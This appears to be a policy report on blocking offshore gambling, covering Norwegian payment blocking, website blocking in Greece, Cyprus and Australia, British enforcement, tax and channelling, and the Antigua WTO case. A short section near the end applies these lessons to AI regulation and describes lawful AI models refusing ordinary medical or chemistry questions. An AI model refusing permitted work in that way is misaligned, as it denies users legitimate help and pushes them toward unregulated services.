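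Recent Norwegian cases involve several of these methods. In one dispute before Finansklagenemnda, Norway's financial complaints board, none of a customer's payments carried the gambling code, but the card company linked them to gambling after noticing their size and number. It warned the customer and, when the payments continued, blocked the account in July 2024. In another case before the board, a customer's money had gone to two cryptocurrency exchanges, PayPal and several other intermediaries. The customer said that it then went to foreign gambling companies.

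The Norwegian gambling regulator, Lotteritilsynet (2024), names 6051 and 6052 as merchant category codes that often conceal gambling payments. The first covers businesses that sell foreign currency or cryptocurrency, among other things. Some banks also flag frequent small payments abroad, or any payment to or from Malta, where many gambling companies hold licences.

These detours cost the operator money even when the payment arrives, because processors charge for the risk they take. Some players also give up when a card fails. Both losses belong in *B*, the revenue lost to blocking, in the inequality for when moving is profitable. They are probably largest for casual players, who have the least reason to open a cryptocurrency account to place a bet.

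### The fall in traffic in October 2006

Nielsen//NetRatings, which measured web audiences, found that American traffic to ten popular gambling sites fell by 56% in October 2006, the month the President signed the Act. MediaPost's *President Signs Bill; Internet Gambling Folds in Half* called this a demonstration of "the profound impact of the law". The table gives figures for seven of the ten sites.

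| US audience, thousands | October 2005 | September 2006 | October 2006 | Change from September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartyPoker.com | 2,412 | 7,476 | 2,503 | −67% |
| Casino On Net | 782 | 1,610 | 454* | −72% |
| Sportsbook.com | 645 | 1,485 | 1,191 | −20% |
| PokerStars.com | 1,137 | 1,653 | 1,349 | −18% |
| UltimateBet.com | 418* | 536 | 511 | −5% |
| Absolute Poker | n/a | 510 | 520 | +2% |
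| FullTiltPoker.com | 302* | 439 | 623 | +42% |

*Below Nielsen's minimum sample size.

The law had a large effect in October 2006 because the companies listed in London left the American market. They included PartyGaming, which owned PartyPoker, and 888, which owned Casino On Net. PartyPoker.com alone lost almost five million visitors. The banks did not cause this effect, since they had no rules to follow until 2008 and no duty to comply until 2010.

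The four poker sites in the table that stayed in the market (PokerStars, UltimateBet, Absolute Poker and Full Tilt) lost about 4% of their combined audience, with anyone who visited two sites counted twice. If American banks had suddenly cut off gambling deposits, these sites should have lost many visitors too.

Full Tilt's percentage rise was from a small audience, and Nielsen marked its figure for the previous October as below the minimum sample size. PartyPoker's audience in October 2006 was 4% larger than a year earlier, so an unusually busy September may have exaggerated the fall. Nielsen counted website visits, which are a poor guide to how much people deposited.

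A better test of the American rules would begin in June 2010, when firms had to comply. But prosecutors seized the web addresses of the three largest poker companies ten and a half months later, so any fall in offshore play after that could be due to either the rules or the seizures.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers at the University of Helsinki looked for evidence that blocking websites or payments works. They did a scoping review, which maps the research on a question without grading each study's quality. They searched four databases for work on gambling, the internet and blocking, and got more than 146,000 results. If a database returned more than 50 results, they screened only the 50 most relevant. Eight studies met their criteria, and they added six country reports they already knew of.

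Of these 14 publications, seven were country case studies, three were legal analyses, three dealt with effectiveness and implementation, and one was a political analysis. Only two ran technical tests of blocking, and both tested website blocking, in Greece and Cyprus. None evaluated the effect of payment blocking. The reviewers may have missed such an evaluation, since they read only a small fraction of the search results and left out work that their university library did not hold. But about 30% of EU and European Economic Area countries had payment blocking by 2018, so the reviewers would probably have found a well-known evaluation.

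No later study seems to have filled the gap. A convincing one would compare deposits by similar players whose banks did and did not block payments, and would trace payments made through intermediaries. Banks hold most of the data needed and have little reason to publish it. The closest substitute is Lotteritilsynet's inspection of 37 Norwegian banks between September 2023 and April 2024.

### Norway's orders to banks

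Norway banned payments to and from unlicensed gambling companies on 1 June 2010, coincidentally the same day as the American deadline. Foreign companies cannot get a licence for casino games or sports betting there because the state-owned Norsk Tipping has the exclusive right to offer them. Norsk Rikstoto has the same right for betting on horse races.

Lotteritilsynet enforces the ban partly by ordering banks to reject particular payments. Its *Forskrift om betalingsformidling for pengespill uten tillatelse* (2018) proposed that these orders could name a gambling company or payment firm, in addition to listing account numbers. Regulations that took effect in January 2020 widened the banks' duties.

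The 2023–24 inspection shows why a name is more useful than an account number in a blocking order. Most banks rejected transfers to a listed account within one working day, and activity on those accounts almost stopped. But one bank reported very few rejected transfers, because the gambling companies changed accounts as soon as an order came out. Lotteritilsynet had also noticed this and thinks such orders mainly put operators and their payment firms to the trouble and expense of switching accounts.

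Orders that name a company mostly affect card payments, and they stopped more payments than other orders did. In April 2023 the regulator ordered banks to reject payments to Fomiline, a Lithuanian payment company. At one bank, 128 payments worth about 38,000 kroner in total still went through over the next six days, but none did after that. Another bank's supplier took more than two months to put the block in place. The bank then stopped 1,372 card payments, so the company was evidently still using the same identity long after the order. Some players whose payments were rejected may still have placed their bets using another card or an e-wallet.

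Lotteritilsynet concluded that compliance with its orders was "not optimal" and that the orders probably had some effect, but it thought the banks' own monitoring stopped more payments overall. Its *Informasjonsbrev til norske banker* (2024) reports that banks rated the orders more highly in a later survey, where 37% named them as the most effective measure against payments to foreign sites.

The case of one payment firm, Damagi Marketing Solutions, suggests how long this can continue. In September 2023 the regulator ordered banks to reject payments to and from the firm's accounts. In March 2026, Lotteritilsynet's *Vedtak med pålegg om å avvise betalingstransaksjoner til og fra utenlandske pengespill* (2026) named the firm and ordered banks to reject its gambling payments. The regulator had given notice of the new order in January, so the firm had more than five weeks to prepare.

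### Did Norwegians stop gambling offshore?

Norway is often cited as a success. *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2024), by the regulator Lotteritilsynet, put unlicensed companies' share of casino games, sports betting and horse racing at 29–35% in 2023. For 2024, SBC News' *Norway regulator says overseas market shrinking year by year* (2025) gives the regulator's range as 22–28%, which Lotteritilsynet's *Norske pengespel 2024* (2025) rounds to a quarter. Focus Gaming News' *Is Norway winning its war on unlicensed gambling?* reports a more striking fall, from 35% to between 22% and 28%, because it uses only the top of the 2023 range. It also describes the 2023 figure as a share of "the riskiest online casino-style games", leaving out sports betting and horse racing.

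The apparent decline did not continue in the next set of figures, from Lotteritilsynet's *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026).

| Year | Foreign share of games in which foreign sites compete | Foreign companies' net revenue, billion kroner |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 36% | n/a |
| 2023 | 29–35% | 1.4–1.9 |
| 2024 | 22–28% | 1.1–1.5 |
| 2025 (new method) | 28–34% | 1.7–2.1 |

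The regulator warns against comparing 2025 with earlier years. It used to rely partly on the published accounts of foreign companies, but those companies have left Norway, much as the listed companies left the United States in 2006. For 2025 it relied partly on estimated visits to foreign websites, multiplied by what Norsk Tipping earns per visit. The result could be too low, because foreign sites lack Norsk Tipping's loss limits and probably earn more per visit. It could also be too high, because the traffic data tend to overstate visits and include teenagers who bet with virtual items from video games.

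Other indicators also conflict. The proportion of adults who had used foreign sites fell from 3.8% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025 in Lotteritilsynet's quarterly surveys, but barely changed in its half-yearly surveys, from 4.5% to 4.4%. Norsk Tipping estimates that its share of casino games rose from 62% in 2023 to 63% in 2024 and 65% in 2025. If that is right, foreign sites still have more than a third of the casino market and have lost share slowly.

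Earlier surveys give little sign that the original payment ban reduced offshore gambling. In *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021) combined interviews with about 28,000 people and estimated that 3.6% of the population used foreign gambling sites in 2005–07, 4.2% in 2008–13 and 4.5% in 2014–18.

Engebø and colleagues were studying other reforms, a ban on slot machines in 2007 and Norsk Tipping's launch of online casino games in 2014, so their figures do not test the payment ban. Online gambling was growing everywhere, and use of foreign sites might have risen faster without the ban. The researchers, one of whom worked for the regulator, thought the new legal games had helped keep foreign use stable. They also cite a study that followed the same people from 2013 to 2015. Half of those who had played online bingo or casino games in 2013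 had stopped by 2015, and half of those who still played used the new Norwegian games.

Lotteritilsynet's surveys found a decline in the use of foreign gambling sites between 2019 and 2022. The decline is consistent with the broader payment rules of 2020 working better than the original ban, but Norway changed several other policies in the same period.

### Why the effects cannot be separated

The best-known Norwegian result is a fall in problem gambling. The University of Bergen's population survey for 2022 found about 23,000 people with a gambling problem, half as many as in the previous survey, according to Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising*. Another 93,000 were at risk, down from 122,000 in 2019. Ståle Pallesen, one of the Bergen researchers, suggested three possible causes: less advertising, stricter payment restrictions by banks, and a debt registry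 that Norway introduced in 2019.

The survey data cannot show how much each of these causes contributed to the decline. The debt registry, the wider payment rules and a ban on foreign companies' television advertising were introduced within about two years of each other, at the same time as the pandemic. Each policy applied to the whole country, so there was no unaffected group of Norwegians for comparison. The advertising ban also took time to work. Foreign companies' television advertising fell by 95% in the year to July 2023, a period that overlaps with the survey or follows it. Calls to Norway's gambling helpline did not fall with the survey's estimate but rose slightly in 2023, perhaps because the people with the most serious problems were not the ones who had stopped.

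The same difficulty affects the market figures. Lotteritilsynet's *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2025) credits the measures together, including fines, advertising bans, talks with media and social media companies, and the monopolies' own efforts. Norway added website blocking in January 2025.

Lotteritilsynet nevertheless believes that payment blocking has probably had the largest effect. Its 2024 report bases that view on conversations with players, discussions in the media and online forums, and statements by banks and gambling companies. Some payment firms and operators left Norway after the regulator told them about the ban. This is reasonable evidence that blocking matters to the industry, but it comes from the body that runs the policy and does not show how large the effect is.

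The regulator also surveyed online gamblers in 2023. Of 182 people who used foreign sites, 99 knew about the payment ban, and 25 of those said it had affected how they gambled. Among 1,832 people who used only Norwegian companies, 47 said the same. In all, 55 people said they now used only the Norwegian monopolies. That is less than 3% of respondents, but it is large compared with the 182 who used foreign sites. This count relies on people knowing why they changed their habits, and it misses anyone who gave up after a failed payment without hearing of the ban.

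Fines may explain some of the departures. Kindred, once the largest foreign company in the Norwegian market, cannot get a Norwegian licence for its main games, so obeying the law means giving up that revenue. In the earlier worked example, strong payment blocking was not enough to make an operator comply with an outright ban. But Kindred also faced daily fines from 2022. Lotteritilsynet thinks such penalties work partly by lowering a company's share price, which would matter little to an unlisted operator.

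Norway could still get better evidence from its own banks. The inspection found that some banks took a day to carry out an order and others took weeks or months. A researcher with access to the banks' records could compare customers at fast and slow banks, and see whether the blocked money stayed in the customers' accounts or moved to an e-wallet or a cryptocurrency exchange. This would measure the effect of individual orders, but not of the ban as a whole.

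The players who remain offshore may be the hardest to move. In 2025 Lotteritilsynet said that channelling was approaching a limit, and that bringing in the rest would take quite exceptional measures. First-time helpline calls about online casinos rose from 281 in 2024 to 422 in 2025, and 65% of the 2025 calls concerned only foreign companies. Atle Hamar, the regulator's director, told SBC News (*Norsk Tipping told to curb enthusiasm of its KongKasino brand*, 2026) that players who reach Norsk Tipping's loss limits may "end up with illegal, foreign operators".

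## Blocking websites and drawing users to licensed operators

Payment blocking does not stop players who find another way to pay, so many governments also order internet providers to block offshore casinos' websites or ask search engines to hide them. These measures are another test of whether intermediaries can stop an offshore supplier. Website blocking is easier to study than payment blocking, because a researcher with a local internet connection can try to open the blocked sites.

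### DNS, IP and URL blocking

An internet provider can interfere at each of the three steps a browser takes to open a web page. First, the browser looks up the site's name on a domain name system (DNS) server, usually the provider's own, to find the site's numerical IP address. Next, it connects to that IP address. Finally, it requests a particular page by its full web address, or URL.

| Method | What the provider does | Cost to the provider | What else it may block | Simple way round it |
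|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS blocking | Gives a false answer, or none, when asked for the site's IP address | Low: a change of server settings | Everything under the same name, including email | The player uses another DNS server, or the operator registers a new name |
| IP blocking | Drops all traffic to the IP address | Fairly low, but the list needs constant upkeep | Unrelated sites that share the IP address | The operator moves to a new IP address |
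| URL blocking | Reads each request and refuses listed pages | High: equipment that inspects traffic | Little, if the list is accurate | The site encrypts its traffic |

Encryption hides the page's address from the provider but usually leaves the site's name visible, so inspection equipment can still block a whole site. Users can get around all three methods with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through a server elsewhere.

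*Government mandated blocking of foreign Web content*, a technical critique of orders to internet providers, quotes an assurance in those orders that DNS blocking "incurs very low personnel costs on only one occasion". Each change is cheap, but a provider must make another whenever the regulator adds a name. The critique also points out that DNS works with domain names and cannot distinguish individual pages. A provider that redirects web visitors will find it very hard to avoid disrupting other services under the same name.

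DNS blocking is very common, probably because it costs little. *The WorldWideBlock Toolkit* (Riedler, Ververis and Bajpai, 2026) found it in every country that blocks websites except Oman. China, Iran, Russia and several other countries also inspect traffic, which takes more elaborate equipment.

### Measurements in Greece and Cyprus

Greece's gambling regulator published its first list of forbidden sites in July 2013. A year later OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, tested the list on Greek networks. Its software requested each site through a Greek provider and again through Tor, an anonymity network, and compared the two responses. It also checked whether the provider's DNS server gave the same IP address for each site as a DNS server elsewhere.

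OONI's *EEEP and Greek Internet censorship* reports that OTE blocked all 438 entries on the blocklist, Cyta blocked 357 (81.5%) and Forthnet blocked only 96 (22%). Cyta's true figure may be higher if a faulty blocking notice caused some of the "not found" errors that at least 80 entries produced on its network. Forthnet's result is harder to excuse, because Greek law exposed providers to criminal penalties and an outdated list does not explain the gap, since Ververis (2015) gives the list's length as 401 to 438 sites.

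*Understanding Internet Censorship Policy* (Ververis, Kargiotakis and colleagues, 2015) examined eight Greek internet providers and found both underblocking and overblocking. It suggests that these differences could make competition between providers unfair, presumably because a provider that blocks less spends less and keeps customers who want to gamble.

In Cyprus, the regulator's blocklist grew from 95 entries in February 2013 to 2,563 in April 2017, according to Lantern's summary of another study by Ververis and colleagues. Many entries were addresses of particular pages, but the internet providers used DNS blocking, which works only on whole domains. The blocking also stopped email to the listed domains, which could have left players unable to email a casino about money still in their accounts.

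*An investigation of online censorship in Cyprus* (Bentham's Gaze, 2018) describes the same research, which drew on more than 45,000 measurements from home connections. Some providers did not tell users why a site failed to open. Others sent users to a server that the betting authority controlled, which could record their IP addresses.

Website blocking has remained uneven since its early days. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) found DNS blocking of sanctioned Russian media in every EU country, but its extent varied by provider. Austrian providers began blocking some sites months after German ones, while providers elsewhere kept blocking sites after they no longer had to.

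A bill before the Greek parliament in 2026 would put forbidden domain names into a "response policy zone" (SBC News, 2026), a list that DNS servers can load automatically. This could keep internet providers from falling behind on updates to the blocklist, but it would not affect players who use a foreign DNS server.

The lists have become much longer. Riedler and colleagues found that since 2020 Poland's gambling list had grown from about 14,500 entries to more than 50,000, and Cyprus's from 13,789 to more than 21,000. But the length of a blocking list is a poor measure of its success. Greek authorities had blocked 11,000 sites by December 2025, when ot.gr's *Greece Battles Surge in Illegal Online Gambling* (2025) reported official warnings of an illegal market worth up to €1.7 billion.

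Filtering systems built to block gambling sites can also be used to block other content, a drawback that gambling statistics don't measure. According to *Website blocking in the European Union* (Ververis, Lasota and colleagues, 2023), gambling lists were among the first reasons internet providers across the EU built these systems. Authorities later extended blocking to file sharing, tobacco and medical information, and the researchers found blocked sites that weren't on any public list.

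### New names for old casinos in Australia

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) made its first blocking request in November 2019. Internet providers had blocked 481 sites by May 2022 (ACMA, 2022). Two ACMA notices, both titled *Latest illegal online gambling websites blocked*, give totals of 1,369 by November 2025 and 1,774 by July 2026. Providers blocked about 21 sites a month between May 2022 and November 2025, and about 50 a month after that.

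Many of the additions are old casinos under new domain names. ACMA's May 2022 notice included Rocketplay Casino. ACMA's *Action on interactive gambling and gambling advertising* (2026) lists rocketplay22.com and rocketplay29.com, as well as vegastars.com and three numbered copies of it. Registering a domain costs an operator a few dollars, while ACMA investigates a service before asking internet providers to block it.

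ACMA also recorded a 95% fall in traffic to the ten most popular sites blocked by June 2021, according to iGaming Capital's *Australian regulator issues blocking orders against affiliates masquerading as reviewers*. Blocking therefore reduced visits to those addresses, but the figure does not measure how many players stopped gambling offshore, because someone who follows a casino to a new address still counts as a lost visitor to the old one.

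The number of services that have left Australia is better evidence. More than 160 withdrew between 2017, when ACMA began enforcing new rules, and May 2022, and the total had passed 230 by July 2026. About 144 had left by the end of roughly the first two years of blocking, so withdrawals have slowed while blocking has accelerated. The operators with the most to lose probably left first, as they did in the United States in 2006. Some services left before blocking began, so ACMA's other enforcement must account for part of the total.

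### What British enforcement achieves

Britain was one of four European countries, out of 29, without legal provisions for blocking websites or payments, according to data collected in 2023 for *Channelling and taxation in European online gambling markets* (Marionneau, Matteucci and colleagues, 2025). The British regulator, the Gambling Commission, instead asks companies to act against unlicensed gambling, and publishes its requests and their outcomes. The table gives its figures for July to September 2026, from *Activity to tackle unlicensed gambling and outcomes*.

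| Target | Requests or notices | Recorded results |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines: individual URLs | 7,677,211 | 3,019,291 removed |
| Search engines: whole websites | 1,835 | 1,339 removed |
| Online platforms: items of content | 110 | 39 removed |
| Illegal operators | 546 | 25 sites geo-blocked |
| Advertisers and affiliates | 169 | 19 sites or advertisements removed |
| Domain registrars and web hosts | 373 | 7 sites removed or suspended |
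| Payment firms | 0 | 0 services disrupted |

Search engines are clearly the most responsive target, but the number of websites removed, 1,339, is a better measure of success than the three million URLs, because each website has thousands of pages. Removal helps most with people who search for a casino and does little to stop players who already know the address or follow a link from a messaging group.

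The figure for payment firms is zero because the Commission sent them no notices that quarter, not because they refused to help. In July to September 2025, it sent three and recorded two disruptions. Three notices are too few to estimate a success rate, but these results give no reason to think the method fails.

Registrars and hosts act much less often. A host can take a casino offline for everyone, while an internet provider can only block it for its own customers. However, many hosts are outside British jurisdiction. The United States had an advantage in 2011 because the company that runs the .com registry is American.

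Operators have become less responsive too. They can comply with a notice by geo-blocking (refusing visitors who appear to be in Britain). From April to June 2025, the Commission sent operators 145 notices and recorded 108 geo-blocked sites. From July to September 2026, it sent almost four times as many notices but recorded less than a quarter as many geo-blocked sites. The ratio is a rough guide, since some responses may arrive in a later quarter and one operator may run several sites. Still, the pattern fits the Australian one, in which threats work best on the first companies to receive them.

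None of this evidence shows how much gambling on illegal sites has fallen. The Gambling Commission says in *Illegal online gambling* that it often applies several measures to the same site and cannot always isolate the effect of one.

Regulators have also begun to act together. On 25 November 2025, the gambling regulators of Austria, France, Germany, Great Britain, Italy, Portugal and Spain issued a joint statement, which the Gambling Commission published as *Regulators call for stronger measures against illegal online gambling* (2025). They promised to share information about illegal operators and knowledge of how to investigate and punish them, and called on social media companies and other platforms to stop these operators from advertising. The statement sets no deadlines and creates no joint powers, and Malta, a major host state, did not sign it.

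### Why a legal alternative helps

Blocking makes an offshore site harder to use, and it deters players more when they can find a similar game on a licensed site. They then have less reason to set up a virtual private network or look for the offshore casino's latest address. A licence also gives operators something to gain by obeying the rules, as in the earlier worked example.

*Strengthening channeling policy* (Järvinen-Tassopoulos, Marionneau and Egerer, 2024) describes channelling as both making the legal service more appealing, with better games, higher payouts or more marketing, and making offshore gambling less appealing. The researchers interviewed 18 Finnish officials and representatives of Veikkaus, the state gambling company, in 2018 and 2019, before Finland had introduced blocking. A Veikkaus board member complained that about €260 million a year was going abroad. A company executive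 said gambling limits were "not very useful" if Finns did not play on the company's site.

An official responsible for preventing gambling harm worried instead that more exciting games from Veikkaus might create new gamblers, who might not stay with Veikkaus. Channelling can therefore succeed in drawing gamblers to licensed operators while more people come to harm.

Finland decided in 2023 to license private companies. Sweden had done so in 2019, and one industry-funded report put the licensed share of its online market at 36% in 2018 and 87% in 2019. Much of that increase must have occurred because many companies that had served Swedes from abroad obtained Swedish licences, so their customers entered the regulated market without changing websites. The state still benefits because it can tax and inspect those companies, but the increase is little evidence of whether blocking can move a player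 from one site to another.

Restricting what licensed operators can offer makes it harder to draw users to them. French law allowed poker but no other online casino games in the period that Marionneau, Matteucci and colleagues studied, so a roulette player in France had no licensed site to choose. Norway's regulator is concerned that players who reach their loss limits may move to unlicensed sites. High taxes could have a similar effect, because a licensed company that pays them may offer worse odds or smaller bonuses. The industry often uses this argument against tax rises, and it is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

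### Tax, blocking and channelling in 29 countries

The usual evidence for low taxes came from two industry-funded reports, each covering six countries. One of them, which a Swedish trade association commissioned from Copenhagen Economics, recommended a tax of 15–20% of gross gambling revenue, meaning stakes minus winnings. Marionneau and colleagues repeated the exercise with data on the EU countries, Britain and Norway for 2018 and 2021. They estimated the equation

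*Ch* = *α* + *β* × *tax* + *γX* + *ε*

where *Ch* is the channelling rate, *tax* the tax rate, *X* a set of other factors, including whether the country has legal provisions for blocking, and *ε* whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient *β* would be negative if countries with higher taxes had lower channelling rates.

Each estimate uses only 14 to 20 of the 29 countries, because some countries tax total stakes instead of gross revenue and others have monopolies. These are the results with both kinds of blocking included. Standard errors are in brackets.

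| Market | Countries | Tax rate | Website blocking | Payment blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, 2018 | 14 | 3.14 (1.01) | 0.02 (0.12) | −0.02 (0.14) |
| Betting, 2021 | 16 | 1.05 (0.61) | 0.16 (0.23) | −0.03 (0.25) |
| Casino games, 2018 | 18 | −0.07 (0.84) | 0.17 (0.21) | −0.11 (0.20) |
| Casino games, 2021 | 20 | 0.04 (0.78) | 0.16 (0.17) | 0.03 (0.14) |

Only the tax coefficient for betting in 2018 is statistically significant at the 5% level. A tax rate one percentage point higher was associated with a channelling rate about three points higher, the opposite of what the industry would expect. The researchers say their method cannot establish that higher taxes caused this difference. Countries with a strong legal market may simply find it easier to tax gambling more heavily.

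They also fitted a curve to the betting data instead of a straight line. Channelling rose with the tax rate up to a turning point between 28% and 37%, depending on the version of the model, and then fell. This range is well above the rate the industry recommends, but a curve fitted to 14 or 16 countries is a weak basis for setting a tax.

Denmark raised its gambling tax from 20% to 28% in 2021. An industry-commissioned report had predicted that channelling, the share of gambling that takes place with licensed operators, would fall from 84% to 76%, but it stayed stable overall and rose for betting.

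None of the blocking results is statistically significant, but the estimates are so imprecise that they rule out very little. For betting in 2021, the 95% confidence interval for website blocking runs from about 35 percentage points lower channelling to about 66 points higher. Most countries had some form of blocking, so few were left without it for comparison. The researchers also recorded only whether the law provided for blocking in 2023, so a country that enforced its rules thoroughly counted the same as one that ignored them.

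Between 2015 and 2021, average channelling rates rose from 42% to 65% for betting and from 24% to 55% for casino games. But the offshore market also grew after inflation, by 4% for betting and 37% for casino games, while the licensed market grew by more than 140%. If the aim is to reduce harm from offshore sites, the volume of offshore gambling matters more than its share, and a rising channelling rate can conceal an increase in that volume.

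### How reliable are the offshore figures?

The channelling rates in the regression, like many of the figures that governments use, come from H2 Gambling Capital, a private data company. *Uncertainties in measuring offshore gambling* (Marionneau, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 reports on Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden and found that 19 of the 24 studies of spending expressly used H2's data. Two reports with similar figures may therefore be based on the same estimate.

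H2 does not publish its full method or margins of error, and it revises past figures without explaining why. In 2022 it estimated the Nordic offshore market for 2023 at more than €1.3 billion, but by spring 2023 it had lowered that estimate to less than €1 billion. A government report that quoted the earlier figure would not reflect the revision. At the time of the review, H2's estimates also left out companies based outside the EU, which are often the hardest to regulate.

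Other methods depend heavily on guesses. One Swedish industry study counted visits to unlicensed websites but had to assume how much each visitor spent. Its channelling rate for the third quarter of 2023 was 83% if offshore players spent ten times as much as players on licensed sites, and 70% if they spent twenty times as much. Another industry survey found a rate of 77% when it excluded people who did not know whether their site had a licence, and 85% when it counted them as using licensed sites.

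Industry-funded reports tend to find more offshore gambling than government-funded ones, but the gap in the Nordic countries is modest. For Denmark, an industry report estimated channelling rates of 80%, 84% and 85% for 2017 to 2019, while the regulator estimated 84%, 87% and 88%, although both used H2's data. For Sweden in 2020, industry-funded estimates averaged 83% and government-funded ones 85%, excluding the study of web traffic.

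Estimates differ much more for Europe as a whole. The European Casino Association, a trade body, says more than 6,200 illegal operators target EU consumers and take most online gambling revenue (SBC News, 2026). The association commissioned the study behind these figures, according to iGaming Capital's *EU states miss out on €22.9 billion in tax revenue*. An H2 estimate cited by Marionneau, Matteucci and colleagues put the offshore share of Europe's online market at about 13%. The two estimates cover different years and may define offshore gambling differently, but growth in the offshore share alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

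The licensed industry gains from a high estimate of offshore gambling, while regulators are tempted to favor a low one because it suggests that their policy works. One official told the Nordic reviewers that bank transactions might be the most reliable source, but none of the 32 reports used them.

### Making lawful AI services attractive

A government enforcing AI safety rules will face the same choice between blocking unlawful services and giving people less reason to use them. DNS blocking of AI websites has been patchy too. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) found that only about half the DNS servers tested at one large Russian provider blocked the site for Meta's Llama models.

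The alternative to blocking is a legal service good enough that few users look for an unlawful one. Illegal gambling sites compete on price, choice of products, speed and ease of use, according to *Global approaches to tackling illegal gambling*, an overview from IAGR, an international association of gambling regulators. AI safety rules can affect all of these. Compliance costs may raise the price of a lawful model, identity checks may slow access, and poorly written restrictions may make the model refuse ordinary questions about medicine or chemistry. A user who switches to an unlawful model because of those refusals also escapes the safety rules that would not have inconvenienced them.

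Channelling cannot draw someone who wants help building a weapon to a licensed service, because no lawful service can offer that help. But it can reduce the number of people with innocent reasons for using an unlawful model. For example, a regulator could let vetted biologists use a licensed model that answers questions it would refuse from the public, with the developer keeping records of what they ask.

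## The trade case Antigua won against the United States

Arrests, payment rules and blocking orders all keep foreign companies from selling to residents. But most governments have signed treaties promising to let foreign companies sell certain services in their markets, so a host state can accuse a market state of breaking a treaty. Antigua filed such a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 21 March 2003, nine months after the US Supreme Court declined to hear Jay Cohen's case. The dispute (DS285) tests the argument's fifth premise, that trade law or trade pressure penalises a market state for acting.

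### What the services agreement requires

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) took effect in 1995 and binds every WTO member. Each member decides which service industries to open to foreigners and lists them in a schedule, along with any limits it wants to keep on each way of delivering the service. An online casino that takes bets from abroad engages in "cross-border supply". In the schedule, "Unbound" for cross-border supply means the member promises nothing, while "None" means it keeps no limits, which is the widest promise it can make.

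Once a member has opened an industry, Article XVI, on market access, bars it from restricting trade in certain ways, such as limiting the number of suppliers or the total quantity of the service. Article XVII, on national treatment, bars it from treating foreign suppliers worse than its own, unless its schedule lists an exception.

Article XIV lets a member depart from these promises for a few purposes, including protecting public morals, public order, and human life or health, and enforcing other lawful rules, such as those on fraud, privacy and safety. A government that relies on the article must first show that its measure is necessary for the purpose. It must then satisfy the article's opening clause, which forbids disguised restrictions on trade and arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where similar conditions prevail.

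### How "recreational services" came to include casinos

The United States did not believe it had promised anything about gambling, so American trade lawyers expected an easy victory, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. The US schedule of commitments never mentioned gambling, but it granted unlimited cross-border access for "other recreational services (except sporting)". The lawyers argued that "sporting" included gambling, so the exception covered it.

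The United States lost this point because of a classification list. During the negotiations that created the GATS, officials circulated a list of service industries, and many governments copied its headings into their schedules. The list matched each heading to a number in a United Nations classification. "Sporting and other recreational services" was number 964, which the UN divided into sporting services (9641) and other recreational services (9649). Gambling and betting services had their own number, 96492, in the second group. The American schedule left out the numbers but followed the headings, so excluding only "sporting" services left gambling covered.

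A three-person panel accepted this reading in November 2004. The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, reached the same result in April 2005. It disagreed with the panel only about the list, which it considered preparatory work for the treaty and therefore weaker evidence of what the schedule meant.

### Why a ban counted as a quota of zero

Article XVI defines most of the limits it forbids by number, and the American laws contained no numerical limits. The Wire Act, under which prosecutors had charged Cohen, bans a way of taking bets, regardless of who takes them or how many there are. The United States argued that such laws regulated how companies could supply a service, which Article XVI does not cover.

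The Appellate Body held that a complete ban on remote supply amounts to a quota because it limits the number of suppliers and bets to zero. On the American reading, a country would have broken its promise by admitting only one foreign casino but not by banning them all.

Antigua did not win every point. It first challenged a "total prohibition", meaning the combined effect of American federal and state law. The panel instead examined three federal laws and the laws of eight states one by one, according to the WTO Appellate Body's report on the case, *United States* (2005). The table compares the two rulings, using the summary in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, a case history from the Office of the US Trade Representative.

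| Question | Panel, November 2004 | Appellate Body, April 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Could Antigua challenge a "total prohibition" as such? | No | No |
| Had the United States promised access for gambling? | Yes | Yes, for different reasons |
| Did its laws break that promise? | Yes: three federal laws and those of four states | Yes for the federal laws; Antigua had not made its case on the state laws |
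| Were the federal laws necessary to protect morals or public order? | No | Yes |
| Did they satisfy the opening clause? | No | No, on a narrower ground |

### Morals and horse racing

The United States defended its laws by arguing that organised criminals could use remote gambling to launder money, children could bet unseen, and compulsive gamblers could play at home at any hour. The panel agreed that these concerns fell within public morals and public order. But it held that the ban was not necessary, because the United States had not first talked to Antigua about whether Antiguan regulation could address them.

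The Appellate Body reversed this finding because talks have an uncertain outcome, so nobody can compare their effectiveness with that of a ban. It also held that a government need not rule out every conceivable milder measure. The complaining country has to propose one, and the government must then show why it would not achieve its aim. Antigua had not proposed a suitable alternative, so the Appellate Body accepted the federal laws as necessary.

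The defence then failed on the opening clause because of a law on horse racing. The Interstate Horseracing Act of 1978, which Congress amended in 2000, appears to let American companies take bets on horse races from people in other states by telephone or online. The US government replied that the Act was a civil statute and that the criminal laws still applied to everyone. The Appellate Body found that the United States had not proved this, and so had not shown that it applied its ban equally to foreign and American companies. It rejected a wider argument that the government's failure to prosecute certain American betting companies showed discrimination, because a few isolated cases were not enough to establish that.

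The United States could have complied by clearly banning American companies, too, from taking remote bets on horse races, or by letting Antiguan bookmakers take those bets. Neither option would have required it to open its market to foreign casinos or poker sites.

### A compliance deadline passes

An arbitrator gave the United States until 3 April 2006 to comply, but Congress did not amend the Horseracing Act. That month the Department of Justice told a congressional committee that it already considered interstate betting on horses illegal, and the United States presented this statement to the WTO as evidence that it had complied. In October the president signed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which excluded anything the Horseracing Act allowed from its definition of unlawful gambling. The new law thus repeated the exemption for horse racing over which the United States had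 lost the case eighteen months earlier. On 30 March 2007 a second panel ruled that the United States had failed to comply.

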